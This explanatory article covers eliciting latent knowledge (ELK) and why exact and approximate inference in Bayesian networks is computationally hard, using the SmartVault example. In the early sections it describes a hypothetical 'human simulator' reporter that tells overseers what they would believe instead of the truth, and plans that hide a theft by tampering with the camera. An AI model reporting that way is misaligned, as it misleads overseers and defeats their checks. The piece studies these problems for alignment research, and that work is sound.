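# When inference in a model's world model is too hard: computational limits on extracting what an AI knows

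## The problem of getting answers out of a model that predicts

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that never show up in its ordinary output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, published the report. The problem is still open, and in a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists it among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

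The usual worry about ELK is that a model will learn to give answers that people find convincing instead of answers that are true. Another obstacle is computational. A model's *world model*, its picture of how the world works and what state it is in, can determine the answer to a question without containing that answer in a form anyone could read off. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out whether White can. If a world model determines some answers only in this way, even a perfectly honest model could not give them in time.

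### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera, plus many sensors and actuators that people do not know how to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the action sequence whose forecast that model rates highest.

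Footage can look fine when the diamond is gone. Some plans end with a diamond on screen because the vault stopped the thief, and others because somebody left a fake on the pedestal or tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues think that installing more cameras may stop working against a sophisticated enough planner. They also dislike that this approach leaves people adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from their own security system.

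Yet the predictor seems to contain the missing fact. It correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a long and complicated plan. If it forecasts a diamond *because* the plan puts a picture of one in front of the lens, its calculation must include the picture somewhere. So the natural proposal is to add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases nobody can check.

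Two different reporters pass that training. A *direct translator* maps the predictor's own understanding of the situation into human concepts. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the description that fits its location. A *human simulator* ignores nearly all of the predictor's understanding. It uses only the footage so far, the actions and the forecast footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. On the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. When a theft leaves no trace that a person could spot, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is still there. Any mistake in the training labels favors the simulator, because it reproduces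 the mistake and so scores better than the translator.

Much of the ELK report concerns how to get the translator and avoid the simulator, but how the translator finds the diamond is also relevant to computational limits. Its search takes fairly little computation, because the work grows only linearly with the number of points. This holds only if the predictor has already inferred what is at each point. If it has not, that inference still has to be done.

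### A network with three variables

To define precisely what the predictor has worked out, Christiano and colleagues assume that it reasons with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every setting of its *parents*, the variables whose arrows point at it. The probability of one complete state of the world is the product of the matching table entries, and the probabilities of all such states make up the *joint distribution*. *Inference* means computing the probability of some variables given observed values of others. The *posterior* is the distribution over the unobserved variables given those observations.

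A very small vault needs three variables. A theft happens with probability 0.01. A thief tampers with the camera half the time, and without a theft nobody tampers. The camera shows the diamond unless there is a theft without tampering. Arrows run from theft to tampering, and from both of those to the camera. Three yes-or-no variables allow eight combinations, and five of them have probability zero here, which leaves these:

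| Theft | Tampering | Camera shows diamond | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0.99 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.005 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.005 |

The forecast adds up the rows in which a diamond appears, 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995. The question about theft, once a diamond is on the screen, asks what share of that total comes from the row with a theft in it:

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{diamond visible}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.995} \approx 0.005$$

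That is 1 in 199. Seeing the diamond roughly halves the probability of theft but does not rule it out, because the camera shows the same thing in the first two rows.

Now suppose that a plan being considered for the vault lets a thief in nine times out of ten, that the camera is always doctored when it does, and that the predictor has learned this while a person looking at the plan sees nothing odd. The predicted probability that the camera shows the diamond rises only from 0.995 to 1, but the probability of theft given a visible diamond rises from 0.005 to 0.9. A direct translator would report 0.9, while a human simulator, which works from the person's numbers, would still report 0.005. Judged by the forecast footage alone, the plan looks slightly better than before, so the forecast doesn't reveal the likely theft even though the network that produced it contains that information.

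### Sampling forwards and reasoning backwards

Drawing a random world from a Bayesian network is easy. You first draw values for the variables that have no parents, then work down the arrows. For example, you draw whether there is a theft, then whether there is tampering given the first result, then what the camera shows. A network of a hundred variables takes a hundred draws. Christiano and colleagues make this point in a footnote and add that going from an observation back to its causes is potentially very hard "because you need to figure out what the best explanation is for that observation".

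The obvious way to go back is to list every possible world, keep those that match the observation and add up their probabilities, as above. The list has eight rows for three yes-or-no variables but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred, which would take a computer some 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second.

Forward sampling, which draws worlds at random and discards those that disagree with what the camera showed, does not solve the problem either. The small vault's camera shows an empty pedestal with probability 0.005, so studying those cases would take 200 draws on average for each world kept. That is tolerable, but any particular stretch of real video is extremely improbable in advance and would require far more draws.

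Encryption is the extreme case, and the ELK report uses it too. Picking a message and a key and computing the ciphertext takes a moment. Computing the posterior over messages from the ciphertext alone is a task that the cipher's designers set out to make prohibitive. Knowing the forward model does not help much, even though it is short and anyone may know it in full.

In the three-variable example, the forecast starts without any observations, so it needs no backward reasoning. The SmartVault predictor, however, starts from footage, which is downstream of the events that caused it. Before it can forecast the second part of the video, it has to reason back from the first part to the state of the room. Hard inference is therefore a problem for the predictor as well as for whoever questions it, and a predictor that forecasts well must have some way of handling it.

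### Polynomial time, NP and #P

Computer scientists have precise terms for how hard a problem is. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. Doubling the size of the input to a cubic algorithm multiplies the work by eight. The listing method scales far worse, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the work.

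*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Could this footage have come about at all?" is such a problem for a Bayesian network. The evidence is one complete state of the world that contains the footage, and checking it means looking up one entry per variable and making sure that none is zero. Finding such a state may be harder. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

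*#P* (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP problems. The task is to count the states of the world that fit, rather than decide whether one exists. Computing probabilities also involves counting. If every source of chance in a network is a fair coin, the probability of some footage is the number of coin sequences that produce it divided by the number of all possible sequences. The posterior probability of theft is the number of sequences that produce both the footage and a theft, divided by the number that produce the footage. A problem is *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. An exact count also shows whether any solution exists, so a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and computer scientists suspect that it is much harder.

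Proofs that turn logical puzzles into networks show that exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard in both senses. These results are about the worst case, meaning that no fast method handles every network unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. A particular network can still be easy, as the one with three variables is.

### What an answer may cost

Christiano and colleagues set the limit on an ELK reporter's computation relative to the model that developers would have trained anyway, without any concern for honesty. They want a modified version of that model that produces the same kind of output and can then answer a question in natural language. The modified version should take a similar amount of computation to train and run in similar time, and its forecasts should be about as good as the original's when nobody asks it anything. Ideally, the additional training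 computation would grow more slowly than the original's, so that a predictor needing a hundred times as much computation to train would need less than a hundred times as much additional computation.

According to one reply in the discussion under the call for proposals that ARC issued after the report, training the reporter might, with luck, cost about 10 percent as much as the predictor. On that view, going from 10 to 20 percent would not be much of a loss, but forcing the predictor itself to work in human terms could be a large one. The cost matters because if a truthful system is far more expensive than an opaque one of equal ability, somebody will build the opaque one.

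The budget is relative to forecasting: a question exceeds it when answering takes much more computation than forecasting did. The reporter therefore doesn't have to be fast in absolute terms, and even a #P-hard question may fall within the budget, since the predictor may have already done most of the computation.

### Why a Bayesian network

Christiano and colleagues expect any real model to reason messily, with heuristics, stray correlations, bits of deduction and perhaps methods that nobody has thought of. They don't assume that neural networks contain Bayesian networks, but use one as an example because of how they do research. A builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which the proposal would fail. The breaker's predictor only has to be possible, not likely, because the aim is a method that works however the predictor reasons.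 A predictor that uses a Bayesian network is possible, and it is simple enough to say exactly what an honest reporter should do. ARC calls it "just one test case" and also considers others, such as a predictor that makes deductions from premises that a neural network generates.

A proof that every computationally feasible reporter fails on some family of Bayesian networks would matter for ARC's worst-case aim even if no trained model resembled those networks, but it would be very weak evidence about any existing model. Christiano and colleagues think a realistic predictor would probably use something like inference in a Bayesian network among its other strategies, which would make the test case relevant, but they present this as a judgement.

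The report also sees no reason, at first blush, why a reporter should be forced to lie or fail merely because the predictor uses a Bayesian network. Computational hardness might be such a reason, depending on how the predictor does its inference. For simplicity, the report suggests imagining a predictor that lists every possible world with its probability. Such a predictor has already done the full exponential amount of computation, and a reporter could answer by adding up probabilities from the same list. The report calls approximate inference more realistic, and an approximate method might predict the footage without ever computing where the diamond is.

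Can answering a question take less computation than making the prediction, or at least add little to the computation the prediction has already used? And if a world model determines the answer to a question, but extracting it would take an infeasible amount of computation, does the model know the answer? Christiano and colleagues give informal criteria for knowledge but no formal definition, so one could say either that the model knows or that it doesn't.

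## Why exact inference in a Bayesian network is hard

Cooper proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) that exact inference is NP-hard. His proof is a *reduction*, a fast mechanical translation of one problem into another. It turns logic puzzles already known to be NP-hard into Bayesian networks, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve the puzzles quickly. Translating networks into puzzles would prove only that inference is no harder than the puzzles.

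### From a formula to a network

The puzzles ask whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. Cooper used formulas made of *clauses* that must all hold. Each clause lists three variables, some perhaps with a "not" in front, and holds if at least one entry in the list is true. A smaller formula with two entries per clause is enough to show the translation:

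$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)$$

In words, x₁ or x₂ must be true, and either x₁ must be false or x₃ must be true.

Every variable becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2. Every clause becomes a node whose parents are the variables in that clause. Its probability table contains only ones and zeros, because the node is true exactly when the clause holds. An output node, Y, is true exactly when all the clause nodes are true. Only the variable nodes are random, and their values determine every other node in the network.

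Long formulas need a refinement, because if Y had 400 clause nodes as parents, its table would need 2⁴⁰⁰ rows, too many to write down. The translation therefore combines the clauses in a chain, as in a three-clause example in University of Illinois course notes. The first node in the chain is true if the first two clauses hold, the next is true if the third also holds, and so on until Y. Each table then has at most eight rows. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 899 nodes with fewer than 5,000 table rows in total, which a computer can write out almost instantly.

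Y is true exactly when the coins land on an assignment that satisfies the formula, so the probability of Y is above zero if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time method for exact inference would therefore decide satisfiability, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

The small formula has eight possible assignments, each with probability 1/8:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | Y |
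|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False | True | False |
| False | False | True | False | True | False |
| False | True | False | True | True | True |
| False | True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True | False | False |
| True | False | True | True | True | True |
| True | True | False | True | False | False |
| True | True | True | True | True | True |

Y is true in four of the eight rows, so P(Y = 1) is 1/2. In three of those four rows x₃ is true, so P(x₃ = 1 | Y = 1) is 3/4. Observing that Y is true therefore raises the probability of x₃ from 1/2 to 3/4. This is the same kind of backward reasoning we used to get the probability of a theft from seeing a diamond.

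### Why the answer is a count

To decide satisfiability it is enough to know whether P(Y = 1) is zero. The exact value contains much more information. With *n* variables, every assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so

$$P(Y=1) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}$$

Multiplying P(Y = 1) by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Counting the solutions of a formula is the standard #P-hard problem, so computing P(Y = 1) is #P-hard too. The University of Washington has set this step as homework in *CSE 573 Assignment 4*.

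Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, which appeared as a longer journal article in 1996, that counting is intractable even for formulas that never use "not". Making every variable true satisfies any such formula, so P(Y = 1) in the corresponding network is obviously above zero, but computing its value is #P-hard. Counting is also #P-hard in general for formulas with two entries per clause, although fast methods can decide whether such formulas are satisfiable. The small formula above is of this kind, but its solutions are easy to count because it has only three variables.

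Inference is also no harder than counting, even when the network's tables contain uneven probabilities. Kwisthout and de Campos, in lecture notes on the computational complexity of Bayesian networks, show how to replace uneven chances with even ones. Suppose a variable takes one value with probability 1/7, another with probability 1/5 and a third otherwise. Their method replaces this draw with 35 equally likely branches, of which 5 lead to the first value, 7 to the second and 23 to the third. Once the whole network is treated this way, every run is equally likely, and the probability of an event is the number of runs in which it occurs divided by a total known in advance. Because #P contains only whole-number counts, they describe exact inference as being in #P "modulo normalization", meaning that it is a count except for the final division.

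A reporter would mostly face questions about posteriors, because the predictor has already seen some footage. Observations do rule out many possible worlds, but exact inference stays #P-hard, and one extra coin is enough to show it. Call the coin x₄, and let a new output Z be true if the formula holds *or* x₄ is true. In the vault, x₄ could stand for a theft in which the thief always leaves a perfect fake, Z for a diamond on the screen, and the formula for the conditions under which the camera shows the diamond when there has been no theft. There are now 16 assignments. Z is true in all 8 with a theft and in 4 of the 8 without one, which gives

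$$P(x_4=1 \mid Z=1) = \frac{8}{8+4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

For a formula with *n* variables and *s* solutions, the posterior probability of theft, given a diamond on the screen, is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + *s*). Anyone who knows this probability exactly can solve for *s*, so a reporter that could always output it exactly could count the solutions of any formula built into the network.

The proof depends heavily on requiring an exact answer. If the formula has 100 variables and no solutions, the probability of theft is 1. If it has a single solution, the probability is lower by less than one part in 10³⁰, which is too small a difference to matter to the diamond's owner. Proving that approximate inference is hard requires other constructions.

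### Which questions are harder

Some questions about the same network are harder to answer than others. In the table below, a problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Question | Example in the vault | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability above zero? | Could there have been a theft at all? | NP-complete |
| Does any complete state of the world have a probability above a given threshold? | Is any full account of the night, down to the last detail, at least this likely? | NP-complete |
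| Is the probability above a given threshold? | Is a theft more than 1 percent likely? | PP-complete |
| What is the probability? | How likely is a theft? | #P-hard |
| Does any setting of *some* variables have a probability above a given threshold, with the others summed out? | Is any account of the diamond's movements at least this likely, whatever else happened? | NP^PP-complete |

*PP*, for probabilistic polynomial time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that come down to whether more than half of all coin-flip sequences lead a fast procedure to answer "yes". Running the procedure many times with random flips and taking the more common answer is not always practical, because the majority can be so narrow that detecting it would take exponentially many runs, which is no real improvement on trying every sequence (Kwisthout, 2011, *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*).

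He also uses the extra coin from above to show that PP problems are at least as hard as NP problems. If the original formula has no solution, Z is true in exactly half of the assignments. If it has at least one, Z is true in more than half. With the small formula, Z is true in 12 of the 16 assignments. A method that can tell whether Z is true in a majority of assignments can therefore tell whether the formula has a solution.

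According to *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018), the threshold question is PP-complete with or without observed values. Repeated threshold questions can determine the exact probability. In the small network, P(Y = 1) must be a multiple of 1/8. It is above 3/8, not above 5/8, and not above 4/8, so it is 4/8. A network with 100 coins would need about a hundred questions. Being able to compare a probability with any threshold is therefore nearly as useful as being able to compute it. Limiting a reporter to "more likely than this" answers would not make its task much easier in the worst case.

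The difficulty of inference sometimes depends on the threshold. Consider the problem of deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, noted that nobody knew whether this problem stays PP-complete when each clause has three literals. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021) gives an algorithm that solves this case in linear time. A clause with three different variables excludes one assignment in eight, so six clauses that share no variables leave only (7/8)⁶, or about 45 percent, of assignments. A formula that at least half of all assignments satisfy must therefore have clauses that overlap a lot, which narrows the search. For networks built from these formulas, deciding whether P(Y = 1) is at least 1/2 is easy, but deciding whether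 it is above zero is NP-complete. When the threshold is part of the input, the problem is PP-complete, as Cozman and Mauá prove.

Finding the single most probable state of the whole world is easier, in this ranking, than computing the probability of one variable. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that the search is NP-hard. But checking a proposed state takes one multiplication per variable, so the threshold version is in NP. Computing the probability of a theft, by contrast, means adding up the probabilities of all the states that include one.

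The problem in the last row of the table combines searching with adding up. Park and Darwiche (2011) call it MAP, for maximum a posteriori, and prove in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that it is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP-style search could solve if it got the answer to any PP question in a single step. The search has exponentially many candidates, and checking even one of them is PP-complete. The result holds even for two-layer networks with nothing observed and every entry in their probability tables arbitrarily close to 1/2, so it doesn't depend on long chains of logic or on tables full of ones and zeros.

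Because MAP is so hard, people often find the most probable complete state and read off the variables they care about. Park and Darwiche warn that this usually gives the wrong answer, and the small formula shows why. Given that Y is true, four complete states tie as the most probable. One of them has x₃ false, so a program that returned it would report x₃ as false when x₃ is true with probability 3/4. If the question is only about x₂ and x₃, the most probable answer is that both are true, because this holds in two of the four states and every other combination holds in at most one. In the vault, a person who asks where the diamond went wants its most probable path, which may differ from its path in the most probable complete history of the diamond and every dust particle.

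Park and Darwiche order the classes as NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP and consider it very unlikely that any two are equal, though nobody has proved that they differ. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives another sign that counting may be much harder than searching. A polynomial-time algorithm that could call a solver for a #P-complete problem could solve every problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that appear to get harder at each level, with NP only the first level above P.

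### From the theorems to one model

Exact inference in Bayesian networks is #P-hard, but that is a worst-case result, and some networks, such as the one for the small formula, are easy. Knowing that a model's picture of the world is a Bayesian network therefore isn't enough to conclude that nobody can get exact answers out of the model.

Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard when the network can be of any type and any set of nodes can be observed. In *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, Suermondt and Cooper say that the worst-case running time for this general case is exponential in the size of the network, but they note in a footnote that no formal proof of this exists for NP-hard problems. Proving P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms but would not establish exponential time, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial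 but more slowly than an exponential.

The conjecture implies only that every polynomial-time method fails on some networks, which may differ from method to method. A method could still work on most networks, or on those that training tends to produce. Some families of networks are known to allow fast exact inference, often because of how their variables connect.

Hardness in this sense is also a property of a *family* of networks whose size grows without limit. Huggins measures that size by the total size of the probability tables. But a trained model's tables have a fixed size. Cozman and Mauá use the term *query complexity* for the difficulty of inference when the network stays the same and only the question and the observations vary. They report that inference is then in P, because a method by Darwiche and Provan converts the network once into a structure from which one can answer any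 question in time proportional to the structure's size.

The structure may, however, be exponentially larger than the network. The theorem allows this because the structure's size is a constant once the network is fixed, so even a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows would meet the definition. Someone who wants to question a particular model therefore can't tell from "#P-hard" or "in P" whether the answers can be computed in practice. That depends on how many operations the best available method needs for that model and that question.

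So the argument needs the premise that the particular network contains a hard problem, that the problem is large enough to matter, and that the question depends on solving it. A network that models encryption can meet these conditions. It could have coins for the message and the key, a node for each logical step of the cipher, and the ciphertext as its observed output. People believe that the posterior over messages is infeasible to compute because experts have tried and failed to break the cipher at that key length. The NP-hardness of inference adds very little support for this belief. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to justify it, because a useful cipher has to be hard to break for typical keys, and nobody has shown that worst-case hardness guarantees this.

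Even then, only some questions are too hard to answer. Suppose the predictor's network includes two thieves who exchange encrypted radio messages, as well as a pressure sensor under the diamond that nobody has tampered with. Working out what the thieves said may be infeasible, because it can be as hard as breaking their cipher. But the owner would ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and answering that may only require checking the sensor's node.

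ARC's research method doesn't by itself remove the need for such a premise, even though the breaker may choose any possible predictor, including one with a very hard network. Cooper's theorem helps the breaker by showing that, unless P = NP, no single polynomial-time procedure returns the exact answer for every network, set of observations and question. But ARC measures a reporter's computation against the predictor's, so a counterexample also needs a predictor that forecasts well without doing the hard computation. Cooper's construction doesn't provide one on its own, because a predictor that had to give the exact probability of Y would already have to count the solutions.

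## When approximation, structure or training makes inference cheap

Cooper's proof concerns exact answers, but the owner of a diamond can accept a probability that is off by a percentage point. For some questions, inference takes very little computation if that much error is allowed.

### Sampling without observations

Suppose the camera is not running yet and the owner wants to know how likely a plan is to end in a theft. Forward sampling draws complete worlds from the network and reports the fraction that contain one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how far this fraction *q* is likely to be from the true probability *p*. With *M* samples,

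$$P(|q-p| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2M\epsilon^2}$$

For an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, set ε to 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for *M* gives

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0002} \approx 18{,}445$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the network or on *p*. With a hundred variables, 18,445 samples take about 1.8 million single-variable draws, which an ordinary computer finishes in under a second.

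Halving the error quadruples the number of samples needed. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that for a formula with *n* variables, an error below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ would be as good as an exact answer, since one could round the estimate to the nearest possible count. Sampling is fast only for errors that are not exponentially small, so it does not contradict the hardness of exact inference.

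A margin of one percentage point is too coarse for rare events, because it allows an estimate of zero for a theft with probability 0.01. The owner might want an error of at most 10 percent of the true value, a *relative* error. A formula in the course notes *Inference By Sampling* gives about 111,000 samples as enough when the probability is 0.01, and about a trillion when it is one in a billion. No method can guarantee any relative error in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. The only acceptable estimate of a zero probability is zero, so such a method would reveal whether a logical formula has a solution. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that even deciding whether a finite number of samples is enough is NP-hard, for the same reason.

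### Sampling with observations

Once the camera has shown something, the sampler has to discard the worlds inconsistent with it, which is called *rejection sampling*. If the observation has probability *p*, keeping 18,445 worlds takes about 18,445/*p* draws. The empty pedestal in the three-variable vault has probability 0.005, so it requires 3.7 million draws. Twenty sensor readings that were each equally likely to have gone the other way require 19 billion, and a hundred such readings require about 2 × 10³⁴.

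*Likelihood weighting* is meant to avoid this waste. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values, samples only the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the observed values given those variables' parents. This doesn't help in the small vault. With the camera fixed at "empty", 99 percent of the samples contain no theft and get weight zero, because without a theft the camera always shows the diamond. Half of the remaining samples contain tampering and also get weight zero, so only one sample in 200 counts, the same as before.

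Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate every conditional probability with an error guaranteed to stay below 1/2. Always answering 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents for each variable.

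A change to the extra coin in the proof for exact inference shows how one observation can make even rough estimates hard to compute. In that construction, the screen shows a diamond if a formula holds or if a thief has left a perfect fake. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, theft has a prior probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰, and the screen shows a diamond. If no assignment satisfies the formula, theft is the only explanation and its posterior probability is 1. If even one assignment does, the innocent explanation had a prior probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is so much greater than that of theft that the posterior probability of theft is below 10⁻³⁰. Even a very rough estimate of this posterior would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

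Randomised algorithms do not help either. Huggins explains that if one could reliably and efficiently approximate these probabilities, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised solution, which complexity theorists do not expect.

### Networks without extreme probabilities

These constructions depend on tables full of ones and zeros. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, gave an algorithm that is provably fast when the conditional probabilities are not extreme. The *local variance bound* measures how extreme they are. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability over all settings of the variable's parents, and the bound is the largest ratio of highest to lowest in the network. The ratio is infinite for a camera that always shows a diamond when one is there and never otherwise. It is 19 for a blurry camera that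 shows a diamond with probability 0.95 when one is there and 0.05 when one is not.

The algorithm works like likelihood weighting, but it divides each weight by its largest possible value. It adds up the results until they reach a preset total, which is about 1,623 for a relative error of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. With one blurry camera, every run adds at least 1/19, so estimating the probability of the observation takes at most about 31,000 runs. The posterior probability of theft is a second estimate, made with "theft" added to the observations, divided by the first.

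Every additional camera multiplies the limit by 19, so it reaches 4 billion runs with five cameras and about 10¹⁶ with ten. The guarantee therefore requires few observed variables, as well as a bounded ratio and an error that is not too small. But Kwisthout notes that the bound on the ratio has to hold only for the variables we observe or ask about. The hidden part of the network can be fully deterministic. When the observations are few and blurry, most of the worlds that forward sampling produces remain at least somewhat plausible, so few samples are wasted.

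Many noisy observations can together be as informative as a precise one, which makes the problem hard again. Kwisthout reports that with no limit on the number of observations, approximation is NP-hard for every local variance bound above 1. Huggins's reading of the 1997 result, that determinism is "the enemy", is therefore true only when observations are few. A single frame of video contains thousands of pixels, so the algorithm's guarantee is of little use for the SmartVault.

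In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a letter to cognitive scientists, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue against the common claim that minds and machines cope with intractable inference by approximating it. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation of some observations, where it is NP-hard even to find an explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but argue that this happens on inputs for which the problem was already tractable. They recommend identifying a restriction on the inputs that makes the problem tractable, and proving that it does.

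The same objection applies to the ELK report's remark that a realistic predictor would use approximate inference. If the predictor's approximation is good, something about its network or its observations must make it good. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, goes further and asks what it means to say that a mind approximates one computation by doing another. He finds problems with three possible interpretations.

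### Treewidth

Exact inference can also take little computation if the network has the right structure. Consider a hundred yes-or-no variables that record whether the diamond is in the vault at each minute, where every minute depends only on the one before. To get the probability for the last minute, we multiply the first variable's probabilities by the table for the second and sum over the first. We then do the same with the second and third, and so on. Each of the 99 steps handles four numbers, so the whole calculation handles 396 instead of the 10³⁰ rows of the full list. The method also works with observations, since we can set the entries that contradict them to zero.

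*Treewidth* measures how far a network departs from this kind of shape. To define it, we join any two variables that share a child and ignore the arrows' directions, which gives the *moralised graph*. We then sort the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree, so that any two variables joined in this graph appear together in some group, and the groups containing any given variable form one connected piece of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. In the chain, each group holds two neighboring minutes, so the treewidth is 1.

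The standard exact methods pass tables between the groups. With yes-or-no variables, a group of *w* + 1 variables needs a table of 2ʷ⁺¹ entries. For a network of 1,000 variables the totals are roughly these:

| Treewidth | Table entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 2 million |
| 30 | 2 trillion |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³³ |

Inference time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables, so inference can be easy even in a very large network. Engineers who build networks by hand therefore try to give each variable few parents, since a variable and its parents must fit into one group. But this doesn't guarantee a low treewidth. The networks that encode logical formulas have at most three parents per variable and can still have a high treewidth, as can networks with a spatial layout. If a vault floor has 100 by 100 tiles and the state of each tile depends on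 its neighbors, the treewidth is at least 100. A detailed model of a physical scene is therefore unlikely to have a treewidth low enough to make inference easy.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, showed that an exact method that accepts every network almost certainly cannot avoid the exponential running time. They assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that deciding satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Their proof translates constraint puzzles into networks while raising the treewidth by at most three, so a fast method for networks of high treewidth would solve puzzles of high treewidth faster than is possible under the hypothesis. The result holds even if the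 task is only to decide whether a probability is above zero.

The theorem does not imply that inference is hard in every network of high treewidth. If every entry in the network's tables is 1/2, for example, inference is trivial whatever the graph's shape. A method might also exploit some other property of the graph, such as whether it can be drawn without crossing lines, but the 2010 paper leaves open whether such properties help. According to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022), a recent conjecture suggests that deterministic algorithms also need memory exponential in the treewidth.

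Sampling and exact inference are fast under quite different conditions. Sampling works well on the tiled floor with a few blurry sensors, where the exact method would need tables of 2¹⁰¹ entries. For the chain of a hundred minutes with a noisy reading for each, the exact method is almost instant, but rejection sampling would hardly ever produce a world that matches the readings.

### Doing the work in advance

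Darwiche and Provan's method of converting a network once and then answering any question from the result is an example of *knowledge compilation*, which also works on formulas. The formula used earlier to illustrate Cooper's proof, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), is equivalent to

$$(x_1 \land x_3) \lor (\lnot x_1 \land x_2)$$

The two sides of the "or" can't both be true, and the two parts of each "and" share no variables, so one can replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. If each variable is a fair coin, the probability that the formula holds is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, which agrees with the count of four solutions out of eight. If x₃ is known to be true, the probability of x₃ changes from ½ to 1 and the sum becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Each new question can be answered with a few arithmetic operations, without listing the assignments again.

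*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares many forms that a formula can take by how compact they are and by which questions they let us answer in polynomial time. An ordinary formula is compact but lets us answer few questions quickly, while forms that allow fast counting can be exponentially larger than the original. Compilation is useful when the compiled form happens to be small, as it is for networks of low treewidth, or when a developer can run one very long computation and has enough memory to store the result.

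*Amortised inference* replaces the compiled form with a neural network that, once trained, quickly outputs approximate posteriors. To train it, the developer draws complete worlds by forward sampling, gives the network the observable part of each as input, and uses the hidden part as the correct answer. Creating these labels doesn't require inferring causes from observations, because each sample already includes both.

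With a suitable training penalty, the best possible output is the exact posterior. In the small vault, 1 in 199 of the worlds with a visible diamond contains a theft. Suppose the network outputs a probability *t* of theft whenever a diamond is visible, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what really happened. The average penalty is

$$-\tfrac{1}{199}\ln t - \tfrac{198}{199}\ln(1-t)$$

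and this is smallest at *t* = 1/199. After training, every question costs one run of the network, however much the training cost.

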